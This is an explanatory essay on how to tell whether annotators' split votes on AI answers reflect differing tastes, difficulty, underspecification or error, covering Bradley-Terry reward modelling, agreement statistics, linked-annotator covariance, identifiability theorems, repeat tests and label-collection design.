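# Telling Subjective Disagreement from Difficulty in Human Labels and Feedback

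## What it can mean when annotators disagree

Developers of AI systems depend on annotators, the people who label data, rate AI answers and say which of two answers is better. Annotators often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two collections of paired AI answers, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several annotators had judged each pair. It found opposed preferences in about 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, after setting aside those where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. Some of this disagreement comes from mistakes, and some arises because a question has more than one defensible answer and the annotators want different things.

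Subjective disagreement and difficulty can produce exactly the same votes. Ten annotators might be asked which of two AI-written proofs of a theorem contains an error. If the faulty step looks routine, six might pick one proof and four the other, in which case either four or six of them are wrong.

Suppose the same ten people compare a pair of answers from MultiPref, where a user has asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer gives a numbered list of things to consider and is 356 words long. The other says in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. Suppose six annotators prefer the long answer and four prefer the short one. Anyone can read both in two minutes, and neither contains a step that is easy to miss. A mathematician could probably get all ten annotators to agree about the proofs by explaining the faulty line, but nobody could settle the necklace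 comparison that way, because the choice doesn't depend on an error that someone could point out.

### From human judgments to a reward model

Votes like these are used in training, mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, simplifies the method to four steps. First, annotators rank or compare AI answers by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If several annotators judged the same answers, the developers combine the judgments by majority vote or some other rule. They use the result to train a reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a score. Then they train the AI system to produce answers that the reward model scores more highly. Some methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the separate reward model but use the same human choices.

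Developers ask for comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). The price is that a comparison yields only a choice, and the developers have to infer the scores behind it. The standard tool for this is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same request, then

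P(an annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to both answers doesn't change the probabilities.

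The formula turns the ten annotators' six-to-four split into a lead of about 0.41 points, whether the question was about proofs or necklaces, because it has one score per answer and no term for the person choosing. Many data sets lack the vote counts needed to calculate even that lead. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) point out in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that the major public preference data sets either have a single annotator per item or keep only one combined label. A reward model trained on combined labels gets a six-to-four split only as a win, without the margin.

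### The causes of a split vote

A question's difficulty is how likely annotators are to miss the answer they would themselves accept as right after careful thought. The proof question counts as difficult because anyone who picked the wrong proof would want to change their vote. HelpSteer2 has a milder case. A user asked for an algorithm that finds a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n, meaning a number whose powers run through the whole group. One answer offered the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers and does not find generators. An annotator with rusty number theory could easily miss the mistake.

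Subjectivity is the degree to which a question has more than one defensible answer, depending on whom you ask. For example, a MultiPref user asked for a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, and got two imitations of the poem. Annotators could reasonably prefer either one, however long they studied them. But the question is not entirely subjective, because a third answer in plain prose would have failed the request for everybody.

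Underspecification means that the question or the instruction leaves out information, so annotators answer different questions. One HelpSteer2 user told the AI system to pretend to be a server running PostgreSQL, a type of database software. In one answer, the system introduced itself as a robust server built to scale. In the other, it printed a command prompt and asked what came next. Both are fair readings of the request, and an annotator who assumed one would mark the other answer down. The annotators' instructions can also be underspecified. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Each may apply their reading consistently. Developers would be mistaken to treat the resulting disagreement as a clash of values, and they need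 to ask a clearer question.

The line between underspecification and subjectivity is not sharp. If the necklace user had asked for two sentences, the dispute over length would also have gone away. As a rough guide, a disagreement comes from underspecification if somebody could have supplied the missing fact and the annotators would then have agreed.

Random error is a slip that the same annotator would probably not repeat. Liu and colleagues use two answers to the question of who is president of South Africa. One answer is Jacob Zuma, and the other is Cyril Ramaphosa, with advice to check for recent changes. An annotator at the end of a long shift may mean to choose the Ramaphosa answer but click on the other one, and would most likely click on the intended answer if asked again the next morning.

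Systematic error is a mistake that one or many annotators would make again. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the common error of preferring a wrong answer because it is fluent. Asking the same people twice does not reveal this error, and neither does asking more people who share the tendency. If nine out of ten annotators choose the wrong answer for its fluency, the one who chooses correctly looks careless.

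Difficulty and subjectivity are properties of questions, while errors occur in particular answers. A hard question makes both sorts of error more likely, but a tired annotator can also make a mistake on an easy one. Some answers fit none of these descriptions. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on sixty years of survey research to argue that people often answer without holding any view. An annotator who must rate an AI system's routine greeting on a 100-point scale will give a number, but might give a quite different one next week. Such a rating is hardly a mistake, because the annotator had no settled opinion to depart from, but it is also not a preference that a developer ought to respect.

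### Where authors draw the lines differently

Most disputes over terms concern ambiguity. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) treat ambiguity that confuses everybody as part of an item's difficulty. Their example is the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", which could mean that either the bird or the cage can talk. They use a separate term for stable differences in what individual annotators think the right answer is. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) instead lists ambiguity among the sources of subjectivity. One of its cases is a text containing a reclaimed slur, where nobody can tell whether the text is hate speech without knowing who wrote it. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) separate ambiguity from both difficulty and subjectivity, and divide it into two kinds. They call it "ambiguity"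 when the instructions lack the necessary information and "impossibility" when the item does.

So authors may classify an unclear sentence as difficult, subjective or neither. Treating it separately, as underspecification, seems more useful because somebody can often supply the missing information, and an analyst who has already classified the case as difficult or subjective may never look for it.

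*Distinguishing Question Subjectivity from Difficulty for Improved Crowdsourcing* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) measures a question's subjectivity by the number of correct options it has. An objective question has one, a partially subjective question has several but not all, and a purely subjective question, such as which colour of shirt somebody likes, has only correct options. The paper's statistical model, Subjectivity-and-Difficulty Response (SDR), estimates the expected number of correct options for each question. This measure suits multiple-choice tasks well but is coarser for comparisons of two AI answers, where it can only range from one to two.

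Authors also disagree about what counts as an error. Xu, Santosh and Plank call a label an error when the annotator gave it for an invalid reason, such as misreading the instructions. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a much narrower notion of legitimate disagreement, in which two annotators may differ over whether the weaker answer in a pair is "normal" or "bad" but must rank the two answers in the same order. That definition excludes opposite rankings of the necklace answers, even though that disagreement is almost purely a matter of taste.

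Annotators can make mistakes even in matters of taste. Chew and colleagues imagine two annotators who both consider sarcasm offensive, one of whom repeatedly fails to notice it. Those labels are wrong by the annotator's own standard. Conversely, Zhang and colleagues observe that annotators may weigh a flaw in an answer differently, so preferring an answer with a factual mistake does not prove that the annotator overlooked the mistake.

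Guessing the cause of a disagreement by reading the answers is therefore less reliable than it sounds. *Diverging Preferences* reports that when three of its researchers independently assigned causes to the same disagreements, their agreement was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

### What agreement statistics measure

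That scale is Cohen's kappa, the most familiar of the agreement statistics. It exists because raw agreement flatters annotators who use one label most of the time. Suppose two annotators check AI answers for safety and each marks 90% of them as safe. Even if they labelled at random in those proportions, they would agree on 82% of the answers. Kappa subtracts this expected agreement, p(e), from the observed agreement, p(o), and divides by the most that anyone could gain over chance:

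κ = (p(o) − p(e)) / (1 − p(e))

If the two annotators agree on 85% of the answers, kappa is only 0.17. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), practitioners generally accept values above 0.6 and regard values above 0.8 as strong.

Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle any number of annotators, missing answers, and ordered scales on which small disagreements should count less than large ones. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example in which two people sort ten items into two categories and agree on six. Because 14 of their 20 labels fall into one category, they would agree on more than half of the items by chance, and alpha is only 0.095.

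Neither formula takes into account why annotators disagree. Ten annotators make 45 pairs, and after a six-to-four split, 21 of those pairs agree and 24 disagree. The counts are the same for the proofs and the necklaces, so a statistic based on such pairs can't tell the two cases apart. Scores for whole data sets have the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, using a version that penalises large gaps between ratings more than small ones. Both figures are low by the usual thresholds, but either careless annotators or careful annotators with different tastes could have produced them.

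In 2008, Reidsma and Carletta's *Reliability Measurement without Limits* showed by simulation that the form of disagreement can matter more than its amount. They generated data with known true labels, corrupted the labels in two ways and trained a neural network on the results. When the simulated annotators made random mistakes, the network was mostly unaffected and matched the true labels better than the corrupted ones. When the annotators overused a single label, the network learned to do the same, and the usual test against the annotators' labels overstated its performance. If the real pattern in the data was weak, this could happen even with a kappa above 0.8, a level that many in the field took as a guarantee of quality. The simulation used five labels and one simple feature, so the general point should apply to other data, but the exact turning points will not.

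High agreement doesn't prove that labels are correct. Harvey and colleagues stress that annotators can agree while all misreading the concept in the same way. Coyne adds that agreement makes sense as a quality check only when annotators have a standard to converge on, such as a fact or the developers' policy. Developers who recruit annotators to represent a population's views have no reason to expect much agreement.

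### From error to information

For a long time researchers mostly treated disagreement as error. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, used medical records to estimate how often each observer errs when the patient's true response is unknown, and many later methods kept the assumption that there is one true answer. Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, urged researchers on language and dialogue to adopt kappa, and a high value came to be seen as a sign of good data. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, rejected the beliefs that there is a single correct interpretation and that disagreement is bad, and proposed using the spread of answers to represent the range of reasonable readings. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, made a similar case for the whole of machine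 learning, from data to evaluation, and Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argued that developers should preserve such variation as a value in itself. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, reviewed more than 110 works and found a shift towards models that predict the distribution of answers instead of one consensus label. Practice has changed more slowly. Seven of the ten researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed still calculated agreement between annotators, and interviewees felt that they often needed high agreement for outsiders to accept their data.

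Under the newer attitude, a developer may treat every minority vote as a perspective, and so mistake slips, misreadings and answers with no opinion behind them for human values. Ghafouri and colleagues raise this objection to work on pluralistic alignment, which tries to make AI systems reflect diverse values. They argue that researchers in this area often debate how to combine preferences before anyone has checked that the answers are preferences.

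### What hangs on the distinction

Developers should correct wrong answers but not differing preferences. If the four annotators had found the real error in the proofs, the developers should train on their answer and discard the other six votes. The six would not object, since they were trying to find the same error. The four votes for the short necklace answer express a preference, so discarding them would only teach the AI system to please people who like long answers and disregard those who don't.

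The rule depends on what the developers asked for. Coyne distinguishes annotators who stand in for the developers, annotators who supply evidence about some fact or about a community's views, and annotators who have a say as representatives of the public. If a company decided that its system should answer briefly and told its annotators to apply that policy, the six who chose the 356-word answer about necklaces made a mistake, whatever their own preferences, and the company can fairly overrule them. If it asked the annotators which answer they preferred, all ten of their answers are correct, and the company still has to decide how long the system's replies should be.

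## Why vote counts cannot show the cause, and what data can

Vote totals don't show why annotators disagreed, but developers can learn something about the cause by recording how each person answered several questions. A person's tastes tend to affect their answers consistently across questions, while their mistakes are more sporadic.

### Two cases with identical votes

In two hypothetical sets of questions, annotators choose between two answers, A and B. In case D the questions are difficult. A is the right answer every time, and each annotator picks it with probability 0.6, independently of their other picks and of everyone else's. In case S the questions are subjective. A is always the longer answer, 60% of annotators always favour it, and the other 40% always favour the shorter one.

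Both cases give a 60/40 split on every question. With ten thousand annotators instead of ten, we could estimate the split more precisely, but it would still be 60/40 in both cases.

Developers can tell the two cases apart if each annotator answers two questions and they record which answers came from the same person. In case D, the probability that an annotator chooses A twice is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and 48% of annotators give one A and one B. In case S, the probability of choosing A twice is 0.60 and nobody gives a mixed pair, because every annotator repeats their first answer.

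Covariance expresses this difference in one number. Count A as 1 and B as 0. Then

covariance = P(A on both questions) − P(A on the first) × P(A on the second)

This gives 0.36 − 0.36 = 0 for case D and 0.60 − 0.36 = 0.24 for case S.

Real annotators also make mistakes. Suppose everyone in case S clicks the answer they don't want 10% of the time. Annotators who like long answers then choose A with probability 0.9, and the others choose it with probability 0.1. A's overall share falls to 0.58. The probability that an annotator chooses A twice is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.49, so the covariance is 0.49 − 0.58² = 0.154.

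| Case | AA | AB | BA | BB | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: difficult questions | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0 |
| S: subjective questions | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| S with 10% slips | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.154 |

A slip rate of s multiplies the covariance by (1 − 2s)². At a 25% slip rate, a covariance of 0.25 would fall to about 0.06, so careless work can hide a real difference in taste.

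An analyst also needs enough annotators. In case D the true covariance is zero, but an estimate from n annotators would vary by chance, with a standard error of about 0.24/√n. With ten annotators the standard error is 0.076, so an estimate of 0.154 would be only about two standard errors from zero. With a hundred annotators, it would be more than six standard errors away. Asking each annotator more questions also helps. Over 20 questions, about 96% of annotators in case D would choose A between 8 and 16 times. In case S with slips, only about 8% would, and the rest would mostly choose A around 18 times or around twice.

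The analyst can do this calculation without knowing which answer is right or which is longer, because swapping the names of the two answers on one question changes only the sign of the covariance.

### What anonymous votes leave open

The two cases are extreme, but the problem is general. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) assume that annotators belong to types and that each type has its own score for every answer. The probability that an annotator chooses one answer over another depends on the difference between the two scores, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The variance of this difference across the population measures how much preferences differ. The paper proves that no M-estimator can consistently estimate this variance from anonymous comparisons.

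An M-estimator adds up a penalty for each data point and picks the estimate with the smallest total. Least squares and maximum likelihood are M-estimators, and so is the standard method Liu and colleagues describe for fitting a reward model to pooled comparisons. "Consistently" means that the estimate gets arbitrarily close to the true value as the amount of data grows.

In the proof, each data point consists of a request, two answers and a vote. The penalty can depend on those things and on the estimate, but not on the annotator's type, because nobody recorded it. With enough data, the only fact about the annotators that affects the average penalty is the overall share who chose each answer. Two populations with the same shares therefore lead to the same estimate, even if the annotators in one all have the same preferences and those in the other split into two opposing groups. The proof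 makes the mild assumption that the two answers in each comparison are independent draws from the same source.

Anonymous votes can also mislead developers about the average preference. In a constructed example from the same paper, half of the annotators choose A with probability 0.967 and half with probability 0.367. A wins two-thirds of the votes, as it would if every annotator chose it with probability two-thirds. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's average lead is 1.41 points in the divided population and 0.69 in the uniform one.

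Shirali and colleagues prove that a better algorithm can't close this gap, because no method, M-estimator or otherwise, can reliably beat chance at using anonymous votes to rank answers by their average score. In one argument, they take any population, multiply everyone's scores by 100, and add 99 indifferent people for each original member. The average scores stay the same, but almost every vote is now a coin toss.

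Indifferent people create a further problem, because a form with only two buttons makes them vote like everyone else. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, include them explicitly. In their model an annotator facing a question may prefer A, prefer B, or do neither, whether because the answers seem equally good, because the annotator can't compare them or because they refuse to choose. If the form demands a choice anyway, the annotator tosses a fair coin. The model has three unknowns for each question:

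- μ, the share of votes for A minus the share for B
- α, the share of responses with no preference behind them
- τ, the persistent disagreement, meaning the variance across annotators of their average vote when A counts as +1 and B as −1

Anonymous forced choices reveal μ and nothing else. The other two can take any values of zero or more that satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

For a 60/40 split, μ is 0.2, so τ can be anything from 0 (case D) to 0.96 (case S). Because votes are counted as +1 and −1, τ is four times the covariance used above, where case S gave 0.24. The share of annotators without a preference can be as high as 80%, in which case 20% prefer A, nobody prefers B, and the rest choose by coin toss.

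This theorem means that if two populations produce the same anonymous votes, any statistical test for telling them apart will be wrong at least half the time for one of them. The assumption that undecided annotators vote by flipping a fair coin makes the analyst's task easier. If they lean towards one answer instead, even μ no longer measures the preferences of the annotators who have one.

### What linked answers add

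Shirali and colleagues avoid their impossibility result with very little extra information. They need pairs of comparisons, with one annotator labeling both comparisons in each pair. They train a model on these pairs to predict how likely one person is to choose A in both of two given comparisons, then apply it to the same comparison twice.

In case S with slips, an accurate model would return a probability of 0.49 for choosing A both times and 0.09 for choosing A and then B. Adding the two gives A's overall share, 0.58. Subtracting the square of that share from 0.49 gives 0.154, the covariance in the table, which is also the variance of the annotators' choice probabilities. Dividing this by the squared slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at the average lead converts it into a variance of scores.

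The method rests on three assumptions. An annotator's two answers must be independent once their type is fixed; otherwise, a bad mood during one session could count as a type. The model must predict well for a comparison paired with itself, even though most of its training pairs contain two different comparisons. The conversion to scores treats the Bradley-Terry curve as a straight line, which works poorly when people disagree strongly. In case S with slips, the two groups' leads are about 2.2 points in opposite directions, and the true variance is 4.6, but the formula gives 2.7 even with the correct average lead. Developers can therefore trust linked pairs to show that preferences differ, but the estimated size of the difference in scores is only approximate.

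Saravanan and colleagues ask for actual repeats, in which an annotator answers the same question twice. The covariance between the two answers equals τ if the answers are independent given the annotator's type. That assumption fails if annotators remember their first answer. τ/2 is also the difference between how often two different annotators disagree and how often one annotator contradicts their own earlier answer. In case S with slips, these rates are 48.7% and 18%, a difference of 30.7 percentage points.

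Repeats don't reveal how many annotators lack a preference. Measuring that requires an abstain option on the form, and α is then the share of annotators who choose it. But this option can't distinguish case D from case S, since everyone in both cases picks an answer. In the paper's simulation, three groups of questions had the same anonymous votes. One group had little persistent disagreement, another had a lot, and in the third many annotators had no preference. A rule that used only anonymous votes sorted them barely better than chance. Adding repeats identified the questions with a lot of persistent disagreement, and adding an abstain option identified those where many annotators had no preference, but only a rule that used both could sort all three groups reliably. The simulated annotators followed the model's assumptions exactly, so this result confirms the algebra but is little evidence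 of how well the model would fit real people's answers.

### Do developers need choices among three answers?

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) argues that when annotators differ and each makes only one choice, only rankings of three or more answers can identify the distribution of their preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of training methods, leaves out the one-choice condition, and so appears to contradict the claim that linked pairs are enough.

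Chidambaram and colleagues assume that an annotator's score for an answer is a weighted sum of its features, such as relevance and style. The weights differ between people, and the goal is to learn how common each combination of weights is. Choices between two answers can make this impossible. Suppose half of the annotators score a long, a medium and a short answer at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half score them at −2, 0 and 2. The vote between any two of these answers will split 50/50, just as it would if nobody cared about length.

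If each annotator now picks the best of the three answers, about 44% will choose the long one, 44% the short one and only 12% the medium one. If nobody cared about length, each answer would get a third. The medium answer is chosen least because hardly anyone with a strong view about length puts it first.

One such question would not be enough, because annotators who all disliked the medium answer for some other reason could produce the same shares. The theorem, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from Fox and colleagues' work in econometrics, requires many questions whose answers differ in all sorts of ways, including by small amounts. It also requires that annotators' weights be independent of the questions they see, and that extreme weights not be too common. Under those conditions, an unlimited number of annotators is enough to identify the whole distribution of weights, even if each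 annotator only picks the best of three answers once and doesn't rank the other two.

The same paper shows that two-way choices can also work if each person makes many of them. With enough varied comparisons, an analyst can solve for one annotator's weights directly. This requires at least as many comparisons as features, and Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B, a fairly small language model. Collecting that many comparisons from every annotator is impractical. The calculation also treats the annotator's choice probabilities as known, but a single vote gives only a rough idea of one.

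Two linked judgments per person can show how much annotators differ, but they can't recover the whole distribution of preferences. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) shows that if each person repeats a comparison d times, the data determine only the first d moments of the distribution of choice probabilities. Two repeats give the mean and variance, and a third adds the skew.

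Two judgments from each person may not show which option leads on average. Suppose that in one town, 80% of people choose A with probability 0.6 and the other 20% choose it with probability 0.1. In a second town, 80% choose A with probability 0.4 and the other 20% with probability 0.9. Both towns split 50/50, and in both, 29% of people choose A twice and 29% choose B twice. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, B leads by an average of about 0.12 points in the first town, and A leads by the same amount in the second. A third judgment from each person would distinguish the towns, because 17.3% of people in the first would choose A three times, compared with 19.7% in the second.

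Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed to rank answers by average score grows with the logarithm of one over the smallest gap between them, so halving the gap adds a fixed number of repeats. A simpler method, which estimates each person's preference by maximum likelihood and averages the results, can need four times as many repeats each time the gap halves. They also propose drawing the number of repeats at random, so that most people answer once or twice and a few answer many times, and giving the long runs extra weight. In one set of simulations, this averaged between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per person. All of these results assume that repeats are independent and that the analyst already knows the steepness of the Bradley-Terry curve. I expect independence to be the weaker assumption, since a person who sees the same two answers for the fifth time will probably remember their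 choice.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested their remedy on simulated annotators, who each made one choice and had one of three artificial personalities. Two of the personalities were exact opposites. With two-way choices, the best-matching models predicted the opposite personalities' preferences with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy. With three-way choices, both figures rose to 58.4%, but accuracy for the third personality fell from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained with the personalities known in advance reached 76.0% and 77.3% on the opposite pair. Even with a guarantee that holds for infinitely many annotators, the method can evidently give modest results with a limited number.

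### How to collect the labels

Most of what these results require takes little effort. Developers should give each annotator a random code that stays the same across sessions, and store every vote with its code. They don't need to record names. Without the codes, nobody can calculate a covariance, and the missing information can't be recovered from a data set that keeps only one combined label per question.

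Each annotator should answer many questions, and each question should go to several annotators. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two AI systems, collects too few votes from each visitor. Aiyer and Shao note that its January 2024 data contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 visitors, an average of fewer than three each.

How developers distribute the questions matters as much as how many votes they collect. Suppose 500 annotators each answer 20 questions from a pool of 1,000, which gives ten votes per question. If each annotator gets a random selection, fewer than one in five pairs of questions will have any annotator in common, so most covariances cannot be estimated. Developers could instead divide the pool into 50 blocks of 20 questions and give each block to ten annotators. With the same number of votes, any two questions in a block would then share all ten annotators.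 Adding four questions that everybody answers would connect the blocks and require 2,000 more votes. The standard error of the covariance between any two of those four questions would be about 0.01.

Developers should assign blocks to annotators at random. If annotators pick their own questions, people with unusual tastes may choose unusual questions, which breaks the condition that preferences are unrelated to the questions people see. Developers should also randomise which answer appears on the left. An undecided annotator who always clicks on the left answer then favours neither answer overall, much as the fair-coin assumption requires.

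Some questions should come back to the same annotator later, because covariance between different questions can miss real preferences. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the first of two "Jabberwocky" recipes and 60% prefer the long answer about necklaces, but the two tastes are unrelated. The pairs of answers will come out at 0.36, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16, exactly as in case D. A covariance of zero between questions therefore doesn't prove that the questions are difficult. If the recipe question came back a few weeks later, most annotators would choose the same poem again, whereas people who had guessed would often switch. (An annotator who overlooked a faulty line in a proof may overlook it again, so consistent answers need careful interpretation too.)

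The form should offer "tie" and "cannot tell" as separate options. Saravanan and colleagues' α groups together all annotators without a preference, and they point out that only a richer set of options can separate them. An annotator who marks two necklace answers as a tie has judged them equally good, while one who marks two proofs as "cannot tell" has reported a difficulty, or perhaps a missing piece of information. Developers can also train on ties, using the extension of the Bradley-Terry model that Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) present in *TODO*. Their subtitle uses the term "ternary preferences", as does Chidambaram and colleagues' subtitle, but the third possibility is a tie in the first paper and a third answer in the second.

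If annotators will visit only once, codes and repeats are of little use, and it is better to ask for the best of three answers. If annotators will return, linked two-way choices are probably enough to show whether stable differences exist.

Even with a good design, analysts can't tell what caused each individual split. Saravanan and colleagues give a guarantee for classifying questions correctly. With the margins from their simulation, it requires about 9,000 pairs of repeated votes to classify one question with 95% confidence. That is a worst-case bound, and their simulations used at most 64 pairs per question. But ten votes are still far too few, so analysts have to pool evidence across questions, usually with a model that uses the correlations between answers.

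### When many annotators share a mistake

Suppose every question in a set is about treating a cold, and one of the two answers always recommends antibiotics, which don't work against the viruses that cause colds. If 40% of annotators believe antibiotics cure colds, they will choose that answer every time. The frequencies of the answer pairs will be 0.60, 0, 0 and 0.40, as in case S, even though the 40% are wrong.

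None of the methods above can detect this. Repeats don't expose systematic errors, and the misinformed annotators won't click "cannot tell" because they feel sure. Three-way choices would reveal a group that gives heavy weight to recommending antibiotics, but not whether that weight comes from a value or a false belief. Saravanan and colleagues say that persistent disagreement may reflect lasting values or something less interesting, such as a different reading of the task.

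Differences in skill cause a milder version of the problem. If half of the annotators find the right answer with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.4, the overall split is still 60/40, but the covariance is 0.04 instead of zero. An analyst who attributed every positive covariance to differing tastes would mistake weaker annotators for people with a different point of view.

Developers need evidence from outside the labels to tell these cases apart. For antibiotics, they can consult the medical literature. They can also show annotators the relevant fact and ask again, which directly tests whether people missed an answer they would accept. Some annotators will switch only to please whoever is asking, so a comparison group should answer again without seeing the fact. Others will reject a true correction, but that doesn't make the question subjective.

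Developers could also edit the answers to test why annotators chose them. Those who chose the antibiotics answer might have preferred it because it was shorter. Developers could remove the advice about antibiotics, keep the length the same and show the new pair to similar annotators. If about 40% still choose the edited answer, the false belief was probably not the main reason the first group chose the original.

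## Asking the same annotator again

Self-agreement is how often an annotator gives the same answer when asked the same question again. It gives developers a baseline for disagreement between annotators, because the slips that make one person contradict themselves would also make two people with identical views contradict each other. Only disagreement above that baseline points to lasting differences between people.

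*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) notes that annotators should agree with themselves on both objective and subjective tasks. For example, two people may name different favourite ice cream flavours, but each should give the same answer when asked again.

Few researchers check whether annotators agree with themselves. When Harvey and colleagues interviewed researchers about their methods, one asked, "Like, check over your own work?" In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched the main archive of language-processing research and found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers reported self-agreement. Many of the others had no annotators to test, but 56 is still a tiny number. More than half of the 56 were about machine translation.

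### The arithmetic for two options

Suppose an annotator has a fixed view about which of two answers is better, but clicks on the wrong one at rate s. They will give the same answer twice if they slip neither time or both times, so

self-agreement = (1 − s)² + s²

With 10% slips this is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. An analyst who observes 82% self-agreement can therefore infer that s is 0.1.

Two annotators who share a view will also agree 82% of the time and differ 18% of the time. Two annotators with opposed views will differ 82% of the time, since they match only when exactly one of them slips. Now suppose that pairs of annotators in fact differ 40% of the time. If q is the share of pairs with opposed views, then

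0.40 = 0.18 × (1 − q) + 0.82 × q

which gives q = 0.22 / 0.64, or about 34%. Annotators whose views split 78 to 22 would produce that many opposed pairs. An analyst who ignored slips would have inferred a split of about 72 to 28.

The calculation assumes that all annotators slip equally often. If half of them never slipped and the other half slipped 20% of the time, they would contradict themselves on 16% of repeats on average, but pairs of annotators who share the same view would differ 18% of the time. The calculation therefore slightly overestimates how common opposed views are when some annotators are more careful than others.

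Another possibility is that annotators never slip but have no view on 36% of the questions and toss a coin for those. Their self-agreement would be 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5, which is also 82%. An analyst can tell the two situations apart by checking which questions get contradictory answers. Slips at a constant rate would spread the contradictions evenly over the questions, whereas coin tosses would concentrate them on the questions on which annotators have no view.

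### How to run the test

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. They suggest drawing the items at random, so that each kind of content is repeated in proportion to its share of the task. They estimate that a job with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each would need 500 extra ratings, adding $250 to the $5,000 cost.

Twenty repeats give only a rough estimate of one annotator's self-agreement. About 14% of annotators whose true self-agreement is 82% would score 70% or lower by chance. But the arithmetic above uses the average across annotators, and 100 such annotators would supply 2,000 repeats, which brings the standard error of that average below one percentage point.

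Annotators who remember their first answer may give it again, which makes disagreements between annotators look more like differences of opinion. If they did this on half of the repeats, self-agreement in the worked example would rise from 82% to 91%. The analyst would then infer a slip rate of under 5% instead of 10%, and conclude that 38% of pairs held opposed views instead of 34%.

Waiting longer reduces this problem but gives people time to change their minds, which the formula counts as slips. Abercrombie and colleagues describe two studies of the interval, one covering minutes to days and the other a week to a month. In both, self-agreement fell as the interval grew. Harvey and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed waiting time. Of the 56 papers in the archive, 15 didn't give enough information to calculate the interval, and most of the rest repeated the items within the same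 session. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest placing at least 20 other items between the two showings of an item, preferably in different sessions, and waiting one to two weeks for the most thorough tests. That seems a sensible compromise, though nobody has shown it is the best.

When the task is to choose between two answers, developers should swap the answers' positions the second time. Someone who always clicks the left-hand answer would agree with themselves every time if the order stayed the same, and never if it changed. Slips alone can't push self-agreement below 50%, so a lower figure over many reversed repeats suggests this habit. Developers could also reverse only a random half of the repeats and compare self-agreement between the two halves to see how common the habit is.

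### What repeat tests have found

In their own test, Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 annotators label the same items twice, two weeks apart. They used 50 items from each of four language tasks, chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. The annotators agreed with themselves 74.2% of the time and with each other 66.7% of the time. Even the most consistent annotator gave the same label only 81.5% of the time.

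One task was to decide whether a text was offensive, and because it had only two labels, the arithmetic above applies. Self-agreement was 74.4% and agreement between annotators was 68.3%, which implies a slip rate of 15% and opposed views in about one pair of annotators in eight. This is a rough estimate from a small group, but it suggests that inconsistency caused most of the disagreement, even on a task many researchers regard as a matter of perspective.

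The same paper proposes using the two kinds of agreement together to classify questions. If annotators agree with themselves but not with each other, the question is probably subjective. If they agree with neither themselves nor each other, the question is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the annotators were careless. To check this, two researchers read the items and labelled each one as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their labels had no significant relationship with either kind of agreement, and Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment failed to validate their scheme.

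The scheme may still be right, because the check was weak. The two researchers agreed little with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task. With 16 annotators, the self-agreement on each item has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so many items could be in the wrong category.

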